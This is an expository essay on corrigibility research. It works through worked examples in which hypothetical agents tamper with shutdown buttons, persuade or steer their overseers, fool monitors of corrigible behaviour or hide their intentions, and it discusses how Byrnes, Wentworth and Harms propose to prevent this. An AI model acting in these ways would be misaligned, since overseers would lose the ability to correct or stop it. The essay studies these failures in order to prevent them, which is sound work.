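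Designers could permit any act that has less than, say, a 1 per cent chance of a violation such as blocking a shutdown. The agent could then perform two acts that each carry a 0.8 per cent risk, although combining them into a single act would exceed the limit. After 100 such independent acts, the chance of at least one violation is about 55 per cent. Applying the threshold to the agent's whole plan prevents this, but once the agent has used up its allowance it can take no further risks, however important the task. Below the threshold, the agent has no reason to reduce the risk, so it would accept a 0.9 per cent chance of blocking a shutdown for a trivial gain.

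A large finite penalty avoids these jumps. If a violation loses 1,000 points, a 1 per cent risk of one lowers the expected score by 10 points and a 0.1 per cent risk lowers it by 1, so the agent always has some reason to be careful. But the agent is again maximising expected utility, and a large enough benefit will justify a violation. Whether the limit is a penalty or an absolute ban, the designers still have to define what counts as blocking a shutdown so that a capable agent can't get around it.

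## What the utility function is defined over

A utility function's domain is the set of things it assigns values to, such as final states or histories. Much of the disagreement about whether a corrigible agent can maximise expected utility comes from people assuming different domains. For example, a utility function can penalise blocking a shutdown if it is defined over histories, but not if it is defined only over final states.

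### Pizza trades and the triviality reply

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why a capable agent should have a utility function. Suppose a customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then accepts a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom. He ends up with the slice he would have had anyway and has lost a penny.

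Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because the customer would have done strictly better by keeping his slice and his penny. No numerical scores for the three toppings could match his preferences, and a customer who followed consistent scores would not have paid to go in a circle. Yudkowsky gives similar arguments for weighing outcomes by their probabilities. Such arguments are called coherence arguments. He admits that his versions are informal and that mathematicians would not accept them as proofs.

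The pizza argument assumes that the customer cares which slice he ends up with. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes imagines a customer who doesn't care about toppings but enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen and back. This customer makes the same trades without wasting money, because the penny buys him entertainment.

Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that if a utility function can be defined over whole histories, any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that, whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates the resulting history above every other. Bales applies this to an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its choices are consistent if it values a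 banana above an apple at time 1, a carrot above a banana at time 2, and an apple above a carrot at time 3.

We can use the same construction for a corrigible agent by assigning 1 to every history in which it behaves corrigibly and 0 to the rest. A corrigible agent then maximises expected utility. But we could do the same for a robot that only waves its arm, or for an agent that resists every correction. So we learn almost nothing from the fact that some utility function fits corrigible behaviour.

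*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's reply as technically sound but argues that it misses a connection between the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. One defence of the original argument appeals to how developers train AI systems. If they reward systems for results, they will tend to weed out any system that uses up its resources by repeatedly returning to the same states, even though some utility function over histories would make its behaviour consistent. This is a good reason to expect advanced AI to care a lot about results, but it rests on a claim about training that the coherence arguments alone don't establish.

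Yudkowsky's own text allows this. His argument applies once an agent has fully specified its preferences, and he doesn't consider it mathematically improper to value one's feelings while making a decision. He only doubts that a moment of feeling certain should outweigh millions of dollars or human lives.

Bales concludes that knowing an AI will maximise expected utility tells us nothing until we restrict the utility functions it might have. Those restrictions have to come from knowledge about AI, for instance about how current training methods shape goals, or from an argument that successful agents tend to have simple utility functions. The claim that corrigibility is compatible with expected utility maximisation is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the utility function is defined over. The claim is false in TurnTrout's model, apart from trivial cases, if the function is defined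 over final states, but it holds for any behaviour if the function is defined over histories. A useful answer needs a domain that can express corrigibility and a utility function over it that somebody could write down or train.

### Final states

In the shutdown example as it stands, the utility function is defined over final states, so preventing a press (9.2) scores higher than leaving the button alone (6). The designers can change the values of running and of being switched off, but they can't assign a value to the agent's interference itself.

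Byrnes illustrates the same limitation with two similar goals. An AI could achieve "the humans will ultimately be in control", which is a goal about a future state, by taking all power away from humans now and returning it much later. "The humans will remain in control" rules this plan out because it also covers everything that happens along the way, and Byrnes argues that for the same reason no ranking of states long after the plan is finished can capture it. An AI that wants whatever future its overseer would want is just as free to choose its methods, which is how fully updated deference can end in resistance to shutdown.

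A commenter on Byrnes's essay objects that final states contain records of the past. If somebody wrote down every event in a logbook as it happened, an agent that cared about the book's contents in the distant future would thereby care about the whole history. The real world has no such book, but the commenter points out that it is full of traces of past events, and that nobody could alter all of them consistently without being noticed.

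Byrnes replies by considering two extremes. If the agent can alter the logbook, it will, and it is then pursuing a future state in the usual way. If the logbook is perfect and tamper-proof, the agent in effect has preferences over histories, and the logbook is just how its designers gave it those preferences. Real records fall between these extremes, and a more capable agent could alter more of them.

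Byrnes also accepts a more abstract version of the objection. The laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of the world at midnight on 1 January 2050 fixes everything that led up to it. Ranking complete states at that moment is therefore equivalent to ranking histories up to then. But a simple preference for telling the truth today would become a preference about the exact arrangement of atoms in 2050, which nobody could write down. Byrnes claims only that there may be no *realistically definable* utility function over future states that produces corrigible behaviour, not that none exists.

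How far ahead an agent looks also matters. An agent that cares only about the world five seconds from now, and gets new preferences every five seconds, has little reason to gather power or protect itself. Byrnes worries about preferences over the distant future. An agent that cares about both the year 3000 and the year 4000 still counts as having preferences purely over future states, because it places no intrinsic value on what happens while it carries out its plan.

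### Histories

If the utility function is defined over histories, the designers can penalise interference directly. Suppose they subtract 5 from the value of any history in which the agent tampers with its shutdown button. An agent with this utility function isn't indifferent to its own tampering, so Thornley's first theorem doesn't apply to it. The table adds a third option, where the agent persuades the human not to press the button, which works as well as tampering.

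| The agent's choice | Probability of a press | Penalty | Expected utility if operation is worth 10 | Expected utility if operation is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 51 |
| Tamper to prevent pressing | 0.1 | 5 | 4.2 | 85.2 |
| Persuade the human not to press | 0.1 | 0 | 9.2 | 90.2 |

When operation is worth 10, the penalty deters tampering, but the agent can still get the full 9.2 through persuasion, which doesn't count as tampering. When operation is worth 100, tampering is worth 85.2 and leaving the button alone is worth 51, so the agent tampers. This is Thornley's worry about an aversion that is too weak.

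The designers can handle high stakes if they can limit them. If operation is never worth more than 100 and shutdown is always worth at least 2, a penalty above 98 deters any action that is certain to involve tampering, even when it turns certain shutdown into certain operation. It is hard to find a true upper limit on the value of a task that the agent may understand better than the designers do.

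A limit on the stakes doesn't help with persuasion. The utility function could penalise persuasion too, since a history includes every conversation. But a penalty for any remark that makes a press less likely would also discourage the agent from truthfully telling its operators that it has fixed a fault. The designers need to penalise manipulation without penalising honest information, even though the same words may serve for either. Suppose the agent says that the job is nearly finished, and the operator decides to leave it running. If the statement is true, whether it was manipulative may depend on whether the agent would have kept quiet about a fact that favoured shutting it down. A record of what people and machines outwardly did doesn't settle what the agent would have done in that other situation.

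Defining utility over histories also doesn't make corrigibility likely. One commenter on Byrnes's essay reports that TurnTrout found preferences over histories would lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states. Some utility functions over histories favour corrigible behaviour, but somebody still has to find one and get an agent to adopt it.

### Counterfactuals

The same commenter argues that being able to turn an AI off is a fact about what *would* happen if the human wanted the AI to stop, not about what actually happens, so it can hold even if she never wants that. Byrnes first tried to express it as a preference over histories, ranking those where he presses the switch and the AI turns off above those where he presses it and the AI stays on. The commenter replied that this preference only requires the press and the shutdown to coincide, whereas people want the press to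 cause the shutdown.

An agent rewarded for matching what a human wants can score higher by changing what she wants. Suppose it receives 1 if its state, on or off, matches her wish and 0 if it doesn't. She wants it off half the time, and its off button works 95 per cent of the time. If the agent leaves everything alone, its expected score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975. If it disconnects the button and makes sure that she always wants it on, its score is 1, even though it would stay on if she wanted it off.

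The commenter sketches a formal version of this. Let *d*(π) be the history that results when an agent follows policy π. A utility function over histories gives the policy a value *v*(*d*(π)), so two policies that lead to the same history must have the same value. If nobody asks the agent to stop, a policy of stopping on request and a policy of refusing lead to the same history. A utility function over policies, or over counterfactuals, can still value them differently. When the future is uncertain, expected utility over histories also distinguishes the two policies, but the difference depends on the probability of a request, which the agent may be able to reduce.

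We can avoid this by making the agent's utility depend directly on the counterfactual. Let *q* be the probability that the agent would stop if we set the human's wish to "stop", whatever wish she would otherwise have had. We add 5*q* to the agent's utility in the shutdown example and assume that she presses the button whenever she wants the agent to stop. If the agent leaves a working button alone, *q* is 1. She wants the agent to stop half the time, and tampering reduces the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.1, so the button then registers only one in five of her wishes to stop, and *q* is 0.2.

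| The agent's choice | Original expected utility | *q* | New expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| Tamper to prevent pressing | 9.2 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| Persuade the human not to press | 9.2 | 1 | 14.2 |

The agent no longer gains by tampering. Unlike an agent with utility indifference, it also has a reason to repair a broken button. If the button stays broken, the agent is certain to keep running, but *q* is 0, so its expected utility is 10. If a repair reduces utility by 0.1, the agent's expected utility from repairing the button is 11 − 0.1 = 10.9, so it makes the repair.

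But persuasion is now the best option by a wide margin. The agent would still stop if the human wanted it to, so it keeps the full 5, and it also benefits from her not wanting it to stop. The new term gives the agent no reason to change her wishes, but it doesn't stop the agent from changing them for the sake of its task. To rule that out, the designers could ask whether the agent would act on the wish she would have had without its influence. They would then have to decide which influence to remove. If they remove all of it, they are considering the wishes of a human who never heard the agent's honest reports, and those wishes may be badly informed.

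Byrnes suggests that histories may be enough if we describe them in full, including the AI's internal computations. We could then score each history from outside by how corrigibly the AI behaves. Each history includes the AI's program, which determines what the AI would have done if someone had asked it to stop. The commenter replies that this runs into self-reference. Suppose that in the highest-ranked history the AI follows tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move. An AI that searches through many strategies and selects tit-for-tat is running a search, so it isn't the simple tit-for-tat program in that history. The commenter thinks a ranking from the AI's own point of view could approximate the outside view, and Byrnes says his own proposal would rely on a concept that involves causality, counterfactuals and self-reference.

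An agent that values counterfactuals can still maximise expected utility, since "it kept running and would have stopped on request" can be an outcome like any other. The difficulty is defining the counterfactual precisely enough for an agent to act on it.

### The interface between human and AI

Persuasion is a problem because the agent can change the human's wishes. For this reason, Wentworth suggested in 2022 restricting the variables over which the agent maximises expected utility. His best guess was that a corrigible AI should not maximise over the interface between itself and the human, meaning the variables through which they affect each other, such as commands and reports. It could still maximise over other variables. The suggestion comes from his idea that the human and the AI should act together as one optimiser of the human's values. Wentworth thinks that much of understanding any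 agent is asking which variables it maximises over and how it measures success.

Suppose an AI switches a machine on or off when its user tells it to. It fulfils 90 per cent of her "on" commands and 60 per cent of her "off" commands, and when it fails, the machine ends up in the opposite state to the one she asked for. She wants the machine on half the time and off half the time. If the AI maximises the share of commands it fulfils, it can raise that share by steering her towards giving "on" commands.

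| What the AI does | Commands fulfilled | Original wishes satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her commands alone | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Steers every command towards "on" | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 |

After steering, the AI fulfils nine commands in ten, but the machine is off only one time in ten when she originally wanted it off. More steering raises the AI's score but satisfies fewer of her original wishes. If the AI changes a share *s* of her "off" wishes into "on" commands, it fulfils 0.75 + 0.15*s* of her commands and satisfies 0.75 − 0.25*s* of her original wishes.

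The AI could also reach 0.9 without steering her, by making "off" commands as reliable as "on" commands. This would also satisfy 90 per cent of her original wishes. But an AI that counts fulfilled commands scores the two methods equally, so it will steer her whenever that is easier than repairing the machine.

Wentworth's restriction removes the incentive to steer. The share of commands that the AI fulfils is

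*P*(on) · *P*(success | on) + *P*(off) · *P*(success | off).

An ordinary maximiser tries to increase this total by any available means. An AI that doesn't maximise over the interface treats *P*(on) and *P*(off) as fixed (at one half each in this example) and tries only to improve its success at each command. Steering then leaves its score at 0.75, while repairing the machine raises it to 0.9. Thornley's neutral agent similarly leaves the probabilities of the possible shutdown times out of its calculation.

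But an AI with no reason to steer her also has no reason to avoid steering her by accident. Suppose it could install a new control panel that makes each command 1 percentage point more reliable but is so confusing that she always chooses "on". The panel raises the AI's score from 0.75 to 0.76, so the AI installs it. The share of her original wishes that it satisfies falls to 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.5, the same as if it had steered her on purpose.

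The AI should also tell its operator that four in ten "off" commands fail, since she might then call an engineer or cut the power. But if it gets no credit for any change in her commands, it has no reason to tell her. It would stay out of her decisions, but it would not help her stay informed, which corrigibility in the broad sense requires.

We could instead reward the AI for satisfying her original wishes. Steering would then lower its score from 0.75 to 0.5, and the control panel would be a bad choice too. But the AI can only estimate those wishes. If it came to trust its estimate more than her commands, it would have a reason to ignore her, and the problem of fully updated deference would return.

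It is also hard to decide where the interface ends. Commands and reports clearly belong to it, but the human can also hear the machine running and feel the room getting warmer, and both may affect what she asks for next. Wentworth's guess also covers a wider set of variables that separate the human from the rest of the world, so that everything else can affect her only through them. Forbidding the AI to maximise over anything that affects these variables would leave it able to do very little, but allowing it to do so would let it influence her through the machine. Wentworth gave neither a proof of the idea nor a precise rule for such cases.

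### Paperclips and humans in control

Byrnes proposes an agent that has preferences about future states and about other things as well. His example is a corrigible version of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The corrigible version scores each possible plan on how well it fits two concepts, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and "the humans will remain in control". It then combines the two scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and chooses the plan with the highest combined score.

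The AI would learn both concepts much as people do, from books and videos. Byrnes compares them to the idea of going to a football game, which combines present actions, later actions, their meaning, and expectations about how the day will go. People can recognise plans that fit this idea and want to carry them out, although nobody has reduced it to a ranking of future states. Byrnes expects future AI systems to be able to do the same.

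Byrnes considers three objections. The first is that the AI's concepts may break down in unfamiliar situations. The AI might detect this when the ideas that make up a concept no longer fit together, and then rate the plan lower or ask a human. Byrnes considers this problem important, difficult and unsolved, but knows of no argument that it makes the approach unworkable. The second is that the AI might change itself so that it is no longer corrigible, or build a successor that isn't. Byrnes replies that the AI would reject a plan to do this because it would score very badly on keeping humans in control, but he acknowledges that the change might still happen by accident. The third is that an AI that cares only about paperclips would make more of them than one with mixed preferences. Byrnes accepts this as an unavoidable fact about competition between AI systems, but adds that people have mixed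 preferences and still invented rocket engines.

Byrnes takes a middle position. He wants an AI that can make long-term plans and pursue goals of its own, but that also cares about how it achieves them. One commenter would rather build systems with no preferences about the outside world, which would be corrigible almost automatically. Byrnes doubts that such systems could do original research or invent powerful technologies.

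### Weights, formulas and strange plans

A critic in the comments asks how the AI would combine its two scores. A weight on human control that is high enough to be safe may make the AI useless, while a lower weight may let it take many small steps that each look acceptable but together leave humans without power. Suppose, for example, that the AI rates each plan's effect on human control between 0 and 1, multiplies the rating by a weight, and adds the number of paperclips.

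| Plan | Paperclips | Control rating | Total at weight 100 | Total at weight 400 | Total at weight 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0.97 | 107 | 398 | 980 |
| Ambitious | 30 | 0.90 | 120 | 390 | 930 |
| Do nothing but protect human control | 0 | 0.99 | 99 | 396 | 990 |

The designers want the cautious plan, but the AI chooses it only at weights between about 286 and 500. At a weight of 100 it chooses the ambitious plan, and at 1,000 it makes no paperclips. If the AI later discovers how to make 50 paperclips with the ambitious plan, no weight leads it to choose the cautious one. Byrnes allows for something more complicated than a weighted average, and a rule that excludes every plan with a control rating below 0.95 would work in this case. But the designers would have to choose that threshold before they knew which plans the AI would find.

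The critic also wants a formula, arguing that if "the humans will remain in control" is a coherent concept, it should be possible to state it mathematically for a simplified model of the world. Without a formula, people can imagine a different balance between the two goals in each case and not notice that the goals conflict. If the concept is incoherent, the critic expects the AI to exploit the gaps in pursuit of its ordinary goal until only paperclips matter to it.

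Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to formalise fuzzy concepts that extend over time, and that he would not publish a formula if he had one, because he thinks it could be dangerous. He takes the human brain as proof that such concepts can motivate a capable mind. This reasonably answers the claim that the approach is impossible, but it is much less useful to a designer who needs to know what the AI will do when the two goals conflict, because people often resolve such conflicts badly.

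The most serious objection is that a powerful AI searches through an enormous number of plans, and the best-scoring plan may score well because of an error in the AI's concept of human control. For example, humans might keep every formal power and approve every decision, while the AI determines what they approve by choosing what they read. Another commenter argues that if designers reward the AI for satisfying a recogniser of corrigible behaviour, the planning part of the AI will treat fooling the recogniser as part of its task.

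Byrnes answers with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. She judges her plans by her own concept of saving the rainforest, so she would refuse a machine that would make her falsely believe she had succeeded, because using it wouldn't save the rainforest. Similarly, an AI that cares about human control would not want to deceive itself about whether humans have it.

But Byrnes also describes Ahmed, a colleague who shares the woman's goal of saving the rainforest and might disagree with her about unusual cases. One of them may think that moving every tree and animal to another planet would save the rainforest, and the other may not. Each could then sincerely pursue the goal in a way the other opposes. Byrnes accepts that this is a problem for his proposal. An AI can reject self-deception and still have a concept of human control that differs from ours in situations nobody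 has considered, and a powerful planner is likely to reach such situations.

Byrnes says he meant the proposal as a reply to an argument that corrigibility is hopeless, not as a plan he expects to work. In a later comment, he says he has become somewhat more sceptical of this line of research. The proposal succeeds as a reply because a planner can be capable without caring only about the distant future. To work in practice, the proposal still needs a reliable concept of human control and a safe way to weigh that concept against the task.

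### What the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assumed

Byrnes originally suggested that earlier researchers had been looking for a corrigible utility function over future states. A commenter pointed out, as Holtman does, that Soares and colleagues used utility functions over histories, and that the original paper on indifference did too. Byrnes accepted the correction but still thought that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected powerful AI to care only about long-term results. He argued that much of Yudkowsky's writing on fully updated deference would be trivially false without this assumption.

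The critic rejects this reading. He thinks MIRI's researchers thought of utility functions as defined over whole worlds, including everything that happens in them, and probably tried something very close to Byrnes's proposal. He also doesn't see why "the humans will remain in control" isn't a preference over future states, since it means that humans are in control at every future moment. Byrnes uses "preferences over future states" only for preferences that ignore what happens while the agent carries out its plan, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

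MIRI's published formal work on corrigibility was not limited to utility functions over final states, so its failures can't all come from that restriction. A richer domain let the researchers write down more utility functions, but it didn't determine which one they should choose. Byrnes may still be right about the goals Yudkowsky and Soares expect powerful AI to have. The papers can't confirm or refute that expectation, because it is a prediction about the goals capable minds tend to have, and in the papers the designers choose the utility function.

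## The argument that corrigibility has a simple core

Defining utility over histories or counterfactuals gives designers more utility functions to choose from, but they still need a way to identify the corrigible one. A short principle that generated corrigible behaviour would provide it. Yudkowsky raised the possibility of such a principle when he described the "hard problem of corrigibility", which is to build an agent that reasons about itself as its builders would.

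### The hard problem

A complete account of human values would have to cover food, friendship, fairness, boredom and much else, and an account of aliens' values would be different. But aliens who built an AI would also make mistakes and want to fix them, and so might an AI that built another AI. If all these builders would want the same thing from the AI they built, that thing could be described without mentioning human tastes. Arbital calls this possibility a compact core of corrigibility.

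Arbital's candidate for the core is that the agent should reason as if an outside force were building it. This force may have made design errors, but it can correct them by observing and acting, as long as the agent doesn't manipulate it or take it apart. The last condition matters because an agent that is uncertain about its goal, and knows that its programmers hold the answer, could dismantle them to learn everything about them, and so get the information without letting anyone correct it. Arbital's proposal calls for a deeper doubt, that the formula linking the agent's goal to its programmers may itself be wrong in a way the agent can't treat as one more probability to average over.

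An agent could apply the principle by imagining that it is building an AI and is prone to errors. It would then behave as it would want that AI to behave, for example if the AI suddenly became much more capable or considered deceiving its maker.

This principle is simple only compared with human values, and nobody has expressed the deeper kind of doubt mathematically. Arbital calls it unnerving to rely on a trained version that nobody can check formally. An agent might seem corrigible while it is less capable than humans, then reconsider the principle once it is more intelligent and do something extreme. Arbital therefore also recommends specific safeguards, such as a suspend button that the agent would keep when it modified itself, and treats the central principle as a second line of defence.

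### A parent that builds a child

Wentworth had mostly ignored corrigibility until 2022, partly because he expected an AI with human values to be corrigible wherever humans wanted it to be. Yudkowsky argued that this was instead a reason to study corrigibility. If humans value being able to correct an AI, then anyone who wants to give an AI human values must also work out how to express corrigibility. Wentworth went back to the older negative results and was not very impressed. He thought researchers had tried a few hacks that didn't work, and that fully updated deference was the only real barrier they had found.

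His argument for a simple core is brief, but it has four steps:

1. An agent with an objective, the parent, builds another agent, the child, to help achieve it.
2. The parent designs the child so that the two together act as a single optimiser of the parent's objective.
3. To act as one, they need a protocol that settles what they tell each other and who decides what. This protocol will probably have some of the properties of corrigibility.
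4. Many kinds of agent would face the same design problem, so they would arrive at similar protocols.

Wentworth then puts a human in the place of the parent.

The third step depends on the parent doubting that it copied its objective correctly. As in the shutdown example, a running child is worth 10 to the parent and one that has shut down is worth 2. Suppose a running child with a badly copied objective is worth −100. The parent always stops a faulty child, but it also stops a sound child by mistake one time in ten. A sound child that obeys the button is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, and a sound child that ignores it is worth 10. A parent that is certain the copy is correct therefore prefers the child that ignores the button, but it prefers the obedient child once the chance of a bad copy is above about 0.8 per cent.

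So even slight doubt is enough to make a parent want obedience. Humans have plenty of reason for doubt, and alien engineers probably would too. An AI that can duplicate itself exactly may have none, so an AI building another AI is weaker support for the argument.

The calculation also explains only why the parent would want an obedient child. If the parent copied its objective badly, the child pursues something else and the two are no longer a single optimiser, but this is when shutdown matters most. The argument therefore explains why a correctly copied child would serve its parent well and pay attention to its signals, but not why a faulty one would let the parent stop it.

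### A human as the parent

Suppose the parent is human and the child can assess a thousand plans in the time she needs to read one. The most efficient arrangement would be for the child to decide nearly everything and consult her only when her answer was likely to change the result. As the child became better at predicting her answers, it would consult her less, and eventually it would override her when it thought she was making a mistake. The results might serve her very well, but she would lose the ability to stop the child when they disagreed. Wentworth's suggestion that the child should not maximise over the interface removes a reason for the child to steer her, but it doesn't guarantee that the child will consult her.

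She is also inconsistent. If she approves a plan on Monday and rejects the same plan on Tuesday, the pair has no single objective to optimise until somebody decides which answer counts. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, gives the example of a man who on Monday wishes he would want to exercise on Tuesday, but doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. An AI that optimised for his Monday wishes might manipulate him into wanting to exercise. Harms thinks a corrigible AI would not change his wishes and would follow his instructions, even if his mistrust were unjustified.

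The fourth step assumes that a shared problem leads to a shared solution. People who delegate work have found many solutions, including contracts, commissions, audits and the threat of dismissal, and aliens might have others. These could all share a structure that leaves open who the principal is. A commenter on Wentworth's remarks points out that "an agent" and "this agent's goals" are probably much easier to express than everything humans value. An AI would need only these general concepts and a way to identify the right agent.

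This is a good reason to think the core might be simple, but the same commenter doubts that the details of human values can be left out. To carry out an order as the person giving it intended, the AI must understand what she left unsaid, including how far it should go. An AI that could do this reliably could also be told to build a utopia, and the commenter doesn't see why that would be much harder.

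Another commenter offered a simple formula that rewards an AI for how much information passes from the user's command into its action, and from its action into the environment. Wentworth replied with an example in which a user is asked about a light switch and answers "on", and the AI then places a coin heads up. Information has passed from her command into the world, but the light is unchanged. The commenter relayed a reply that the full method also rewards information passing from the environment to the user, which is supposed to make the link between commands and results intuitive, but the formula still has no term for what the user means.

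### Why simplicity would matter

Wentworth's preferred strategy is to work out how to read the concepts inside an AI, then see which goals are easy to express in terms of them. A goal that can be expressed briefly in those concepts needs less precision to instil and is easier to check. If corrigibility has a simple mathematical form, researchers can derive its implications and test whether the concept they have found inside the AI shares them. With human values, they could never be sure that the AI's version was complete.

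*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* adds a further reason, which applies if human concepts have no faithful translation into the AI's ontology. Builders could not then give the AI human values, or even get it to follow instructions reliably. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would have its own concept of "humans" and might replace us with something that fitted that concept but took fewer resources. It would also know that its goals would eventually diverge from ours, so it would have a reason to hide its intentions. Wentworth says one of Yudkowsky's hopes is that corrigibility might be the one concept that translates even into such an alien ontology.

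Which of these advantages apply depends on how well human concepts translate into the AI's ontology. If the ontology is that alien, Wentworth expects interpretability to yield at best weak correlations, so researchers could not easily check whether the AI's concept was corrigibility. If human concepts translate well, researchers could check, but they could also aim for instruction-following or human values instead. Simplicity would make the most difference in the intermediate case, where most human concepts have faithful but very long translations.

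The objection that corrigibility is a reflective concept, one that depends on the mind using it, applies here too. One reply is that an AI could learn such concepts without sharing human psychology, just as a person who met intelligent aliens could learn to predict what they find easy to understand. This suggests an AI could learn what keeps a human informed and in control. But it would have to learn this as a set of facts about humans, and each fact it needed would make the translation longer.

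### Employees, dogs and delegates

The definition of a natural latent offers a stricter test. The parts of the system would be different kinds of corrigible behaviour, such as stopping when told and reporting one's own mistakes, and the latent would be a single disposition behind them. Redundancy requires each behaviour to reveal the disposition, so each must also predict the others.

Suppose half of a large group of agents stop when told and half report their mistakes. If the two behaviours are unrelated, knowing one leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the other. If nine in ten of the agents that stop also report their mistakes, and only one in ten of the others do, about 0.47 bits remain. For a natural latent, the remaining uncertainty should be close to zero.

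Familiar examples suggest that some of the behaviours often occur without the others. A trained dog drops a stick when told but doesn't alert its owner when it has stolen food. An employee may be open about his mistakes and still fight his dismissal. A lawyer comes closer to showing all the behaviours, since she follows her client's instructions, keeps him informed and hands over the files if he replaces her. But she also has professional rules to follow and a reputation to protect, and she will refuse some orders.

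We could instead split a thousand good delegates into two batches, as Wentworth and Lorell do with rolls of a die. Both batches would probably give much the same picture of a good delegate, so that picture might pass the test. But it would include wages, ambition and ordinary decency, which are not part of corrigibility. Harms says that the best employees bring human values to their work, and that his own examples of corrigible behaviour might seem psychopathic in a human. An AI that learned from people would therefore see few pure examples of corrigibility, if any.

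Language models provide a little evidence on this. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) report that models connect the word "corrigibility" with ethical reasoning, balancing different people's interests and long-term planning, so they use an invented word, "anapartistic", in their training material to avoid these associations. The problem may lie more with the word than with the concept. A mind can also form a concept without seeing an instance of it, as people did with frictionless surfaces, and an AI might arrive at corrigibility by thinking about how to delegate. But the argument would then depend again on the parent and child example, without support from observed systems.

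### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms believes that the core exists and that people can recognise it. In a 2024 essay series, he describes a corrigible agent as one that cautiously reflects on itself as a flawed tool and focuses on empowering its principal to fix its flaws and mistakes. He argues that obedience, openness, caution and willingness to shut down follow from this.

He illustrates the idea with stories about an agent called Cora and her principal, Prince. Cora finds a candle burning in an empty room. If she blows it out by mistake, Prince can light it again, but if she leaves it burning by mistake, he can't get the wax back. So she blows it out and tells him. When Prince asks for drawings of cats, she treats the order as a correction of her failure to draw cats, and obeys. She doesn't build a factory to produce more drawings, because a factory would be hard to undo.

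Cora's disposition differs from wanting what the principal wants. In another of Harms's examples, an agent is buying groceries for a woman who is sad. The agent has money left over and knows that she would like ice cream. An agent that shared her values would buy some, but a corrigible agent would not, because she hasn't asked for it.

Potham and Harms apply the distinction strictly. They count it as a failure of corrigibility if an agent gives usable tins to a food bank when its principal has told it to throw away all the food in the pantry, or if it refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. On their account, corrigibility is simpler than human values because it leaves moral judgement to the principal, so the outcome depends heavily on who the principal is. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, recorded in October 2025, Harms calls his own plan "extremely dangerous"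 and says it would be much wiser to slow down AI development.

Harms proposes making corrigibility the agent's only goal, which he calls Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST). Any other goal would give the agent reasons to resist correction, and these might eventually outweigh its reasons to accept it. He also thinks it was a mistake to start with a single component such as a shutdown button. He compares this to growing an animal's organs separately and stitching them together. If the result is dead, that is little evidence about whether a whole animal could live.

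A commenter objects that the stories show why each property is useful but not that the properties belong to one concept. The objection has some force, because the candle story requires a judgement about which losses matter. If the candle was part of a vigil, blowing it out is the irreversible mistake, which is partly why Cora reports what she did. Harms compares his one-sentence definition to a checksum. It can confirm that someone has the right concept, but it won't reliably give the concept to someone who lacks it.

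There is little experimental evidence either way. Potham and Harms propose training models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters to be purely corrigible and testing whether the disposition persists as model size increases, but they report no results. According to Harms, essentially no empirical work had followed from his proposal by the time of the interview with Wiblin.

### A formula for empowerment

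Harms also tried to write the core down mathematically. *corrigibility should be an ais only goal* (2024) summarises his equation as empowerment times low impact. The empowerment part is

power(*x*) = E[*v*(*d*)] − E[*v*(*d*′)].

*x* is the situation, including the AI. The values *v* and *v*′ are two independent draws from a fixed distribution of values a person might have. In both terms, the principal's real values are *v*′, but the result is scored by *v*. In the first term, she acts as if she had the values *v*, and the result is *d*. In the second, she acts on *v*′, and the result is *d*′. The difference between the terms is how much better the result is, by the standard of *v*, when her actions express *v* than when they express other values.

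Suppose she wants either pizza or salad, with equal probability, and gives the AI an order. The right meal is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the AI serves what she orders, the first term is 1, because the order and the score both come from *v*. The second term is 0.5, because the order comes from *v*′ and matches *v* only half the time. Her power is therefore 0.5. If the AI reads her mind and ignores her order, both terms are 0.5 and her power is 0, even though she always gets the meal she wants.

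Even if an AI maximising this formula knew exactly what she wanted, it would have no reason to act on that knowledge instead of her order. This is the formula's main achievement, because deference based on uncertainty fails in that case. A commenter asked why the AI wouldn't persuade her always to order pizza. In this example, the AI would gain nothing by doing so, because her order would no longer depend on her values and her power would fall to 0.

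In 2025, Harms reported that the formula gives an AI a reason to ruin the world. The AI can check whether a person's order matches her real values, then follow the order if it doesn't and cause a disaster worth −100 by any standard if it does. When *v* and *v*′ are the same, the two terms cancel, so the disaster doesn't count against the AI. When they differ, the first term is 1 and the second is −100, a difference of 101. The average is 50.5, far above the 0.5 for obedience. Because people usually order what they want, this policy would usually lead to the disaster.

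The table compares the formula with two repairs that Harms considered. One removes the second term. The other keeps it but adds another random draw, so that in the second term, too, the principal's real values are independent of the ones she acts on.

| What the AI does | Original formula | Second term removed | Extra random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves what she orders | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Serves what she wants, whatever she orders | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
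| Causes a disaster if her order matches what she wants, and otherwise serves the order | 50.5 | −49.5 | 0.25 |
| Serves the order in a way that is terrible (−100) by the values she didn't express | 50.5 | 1 | 50.5 |

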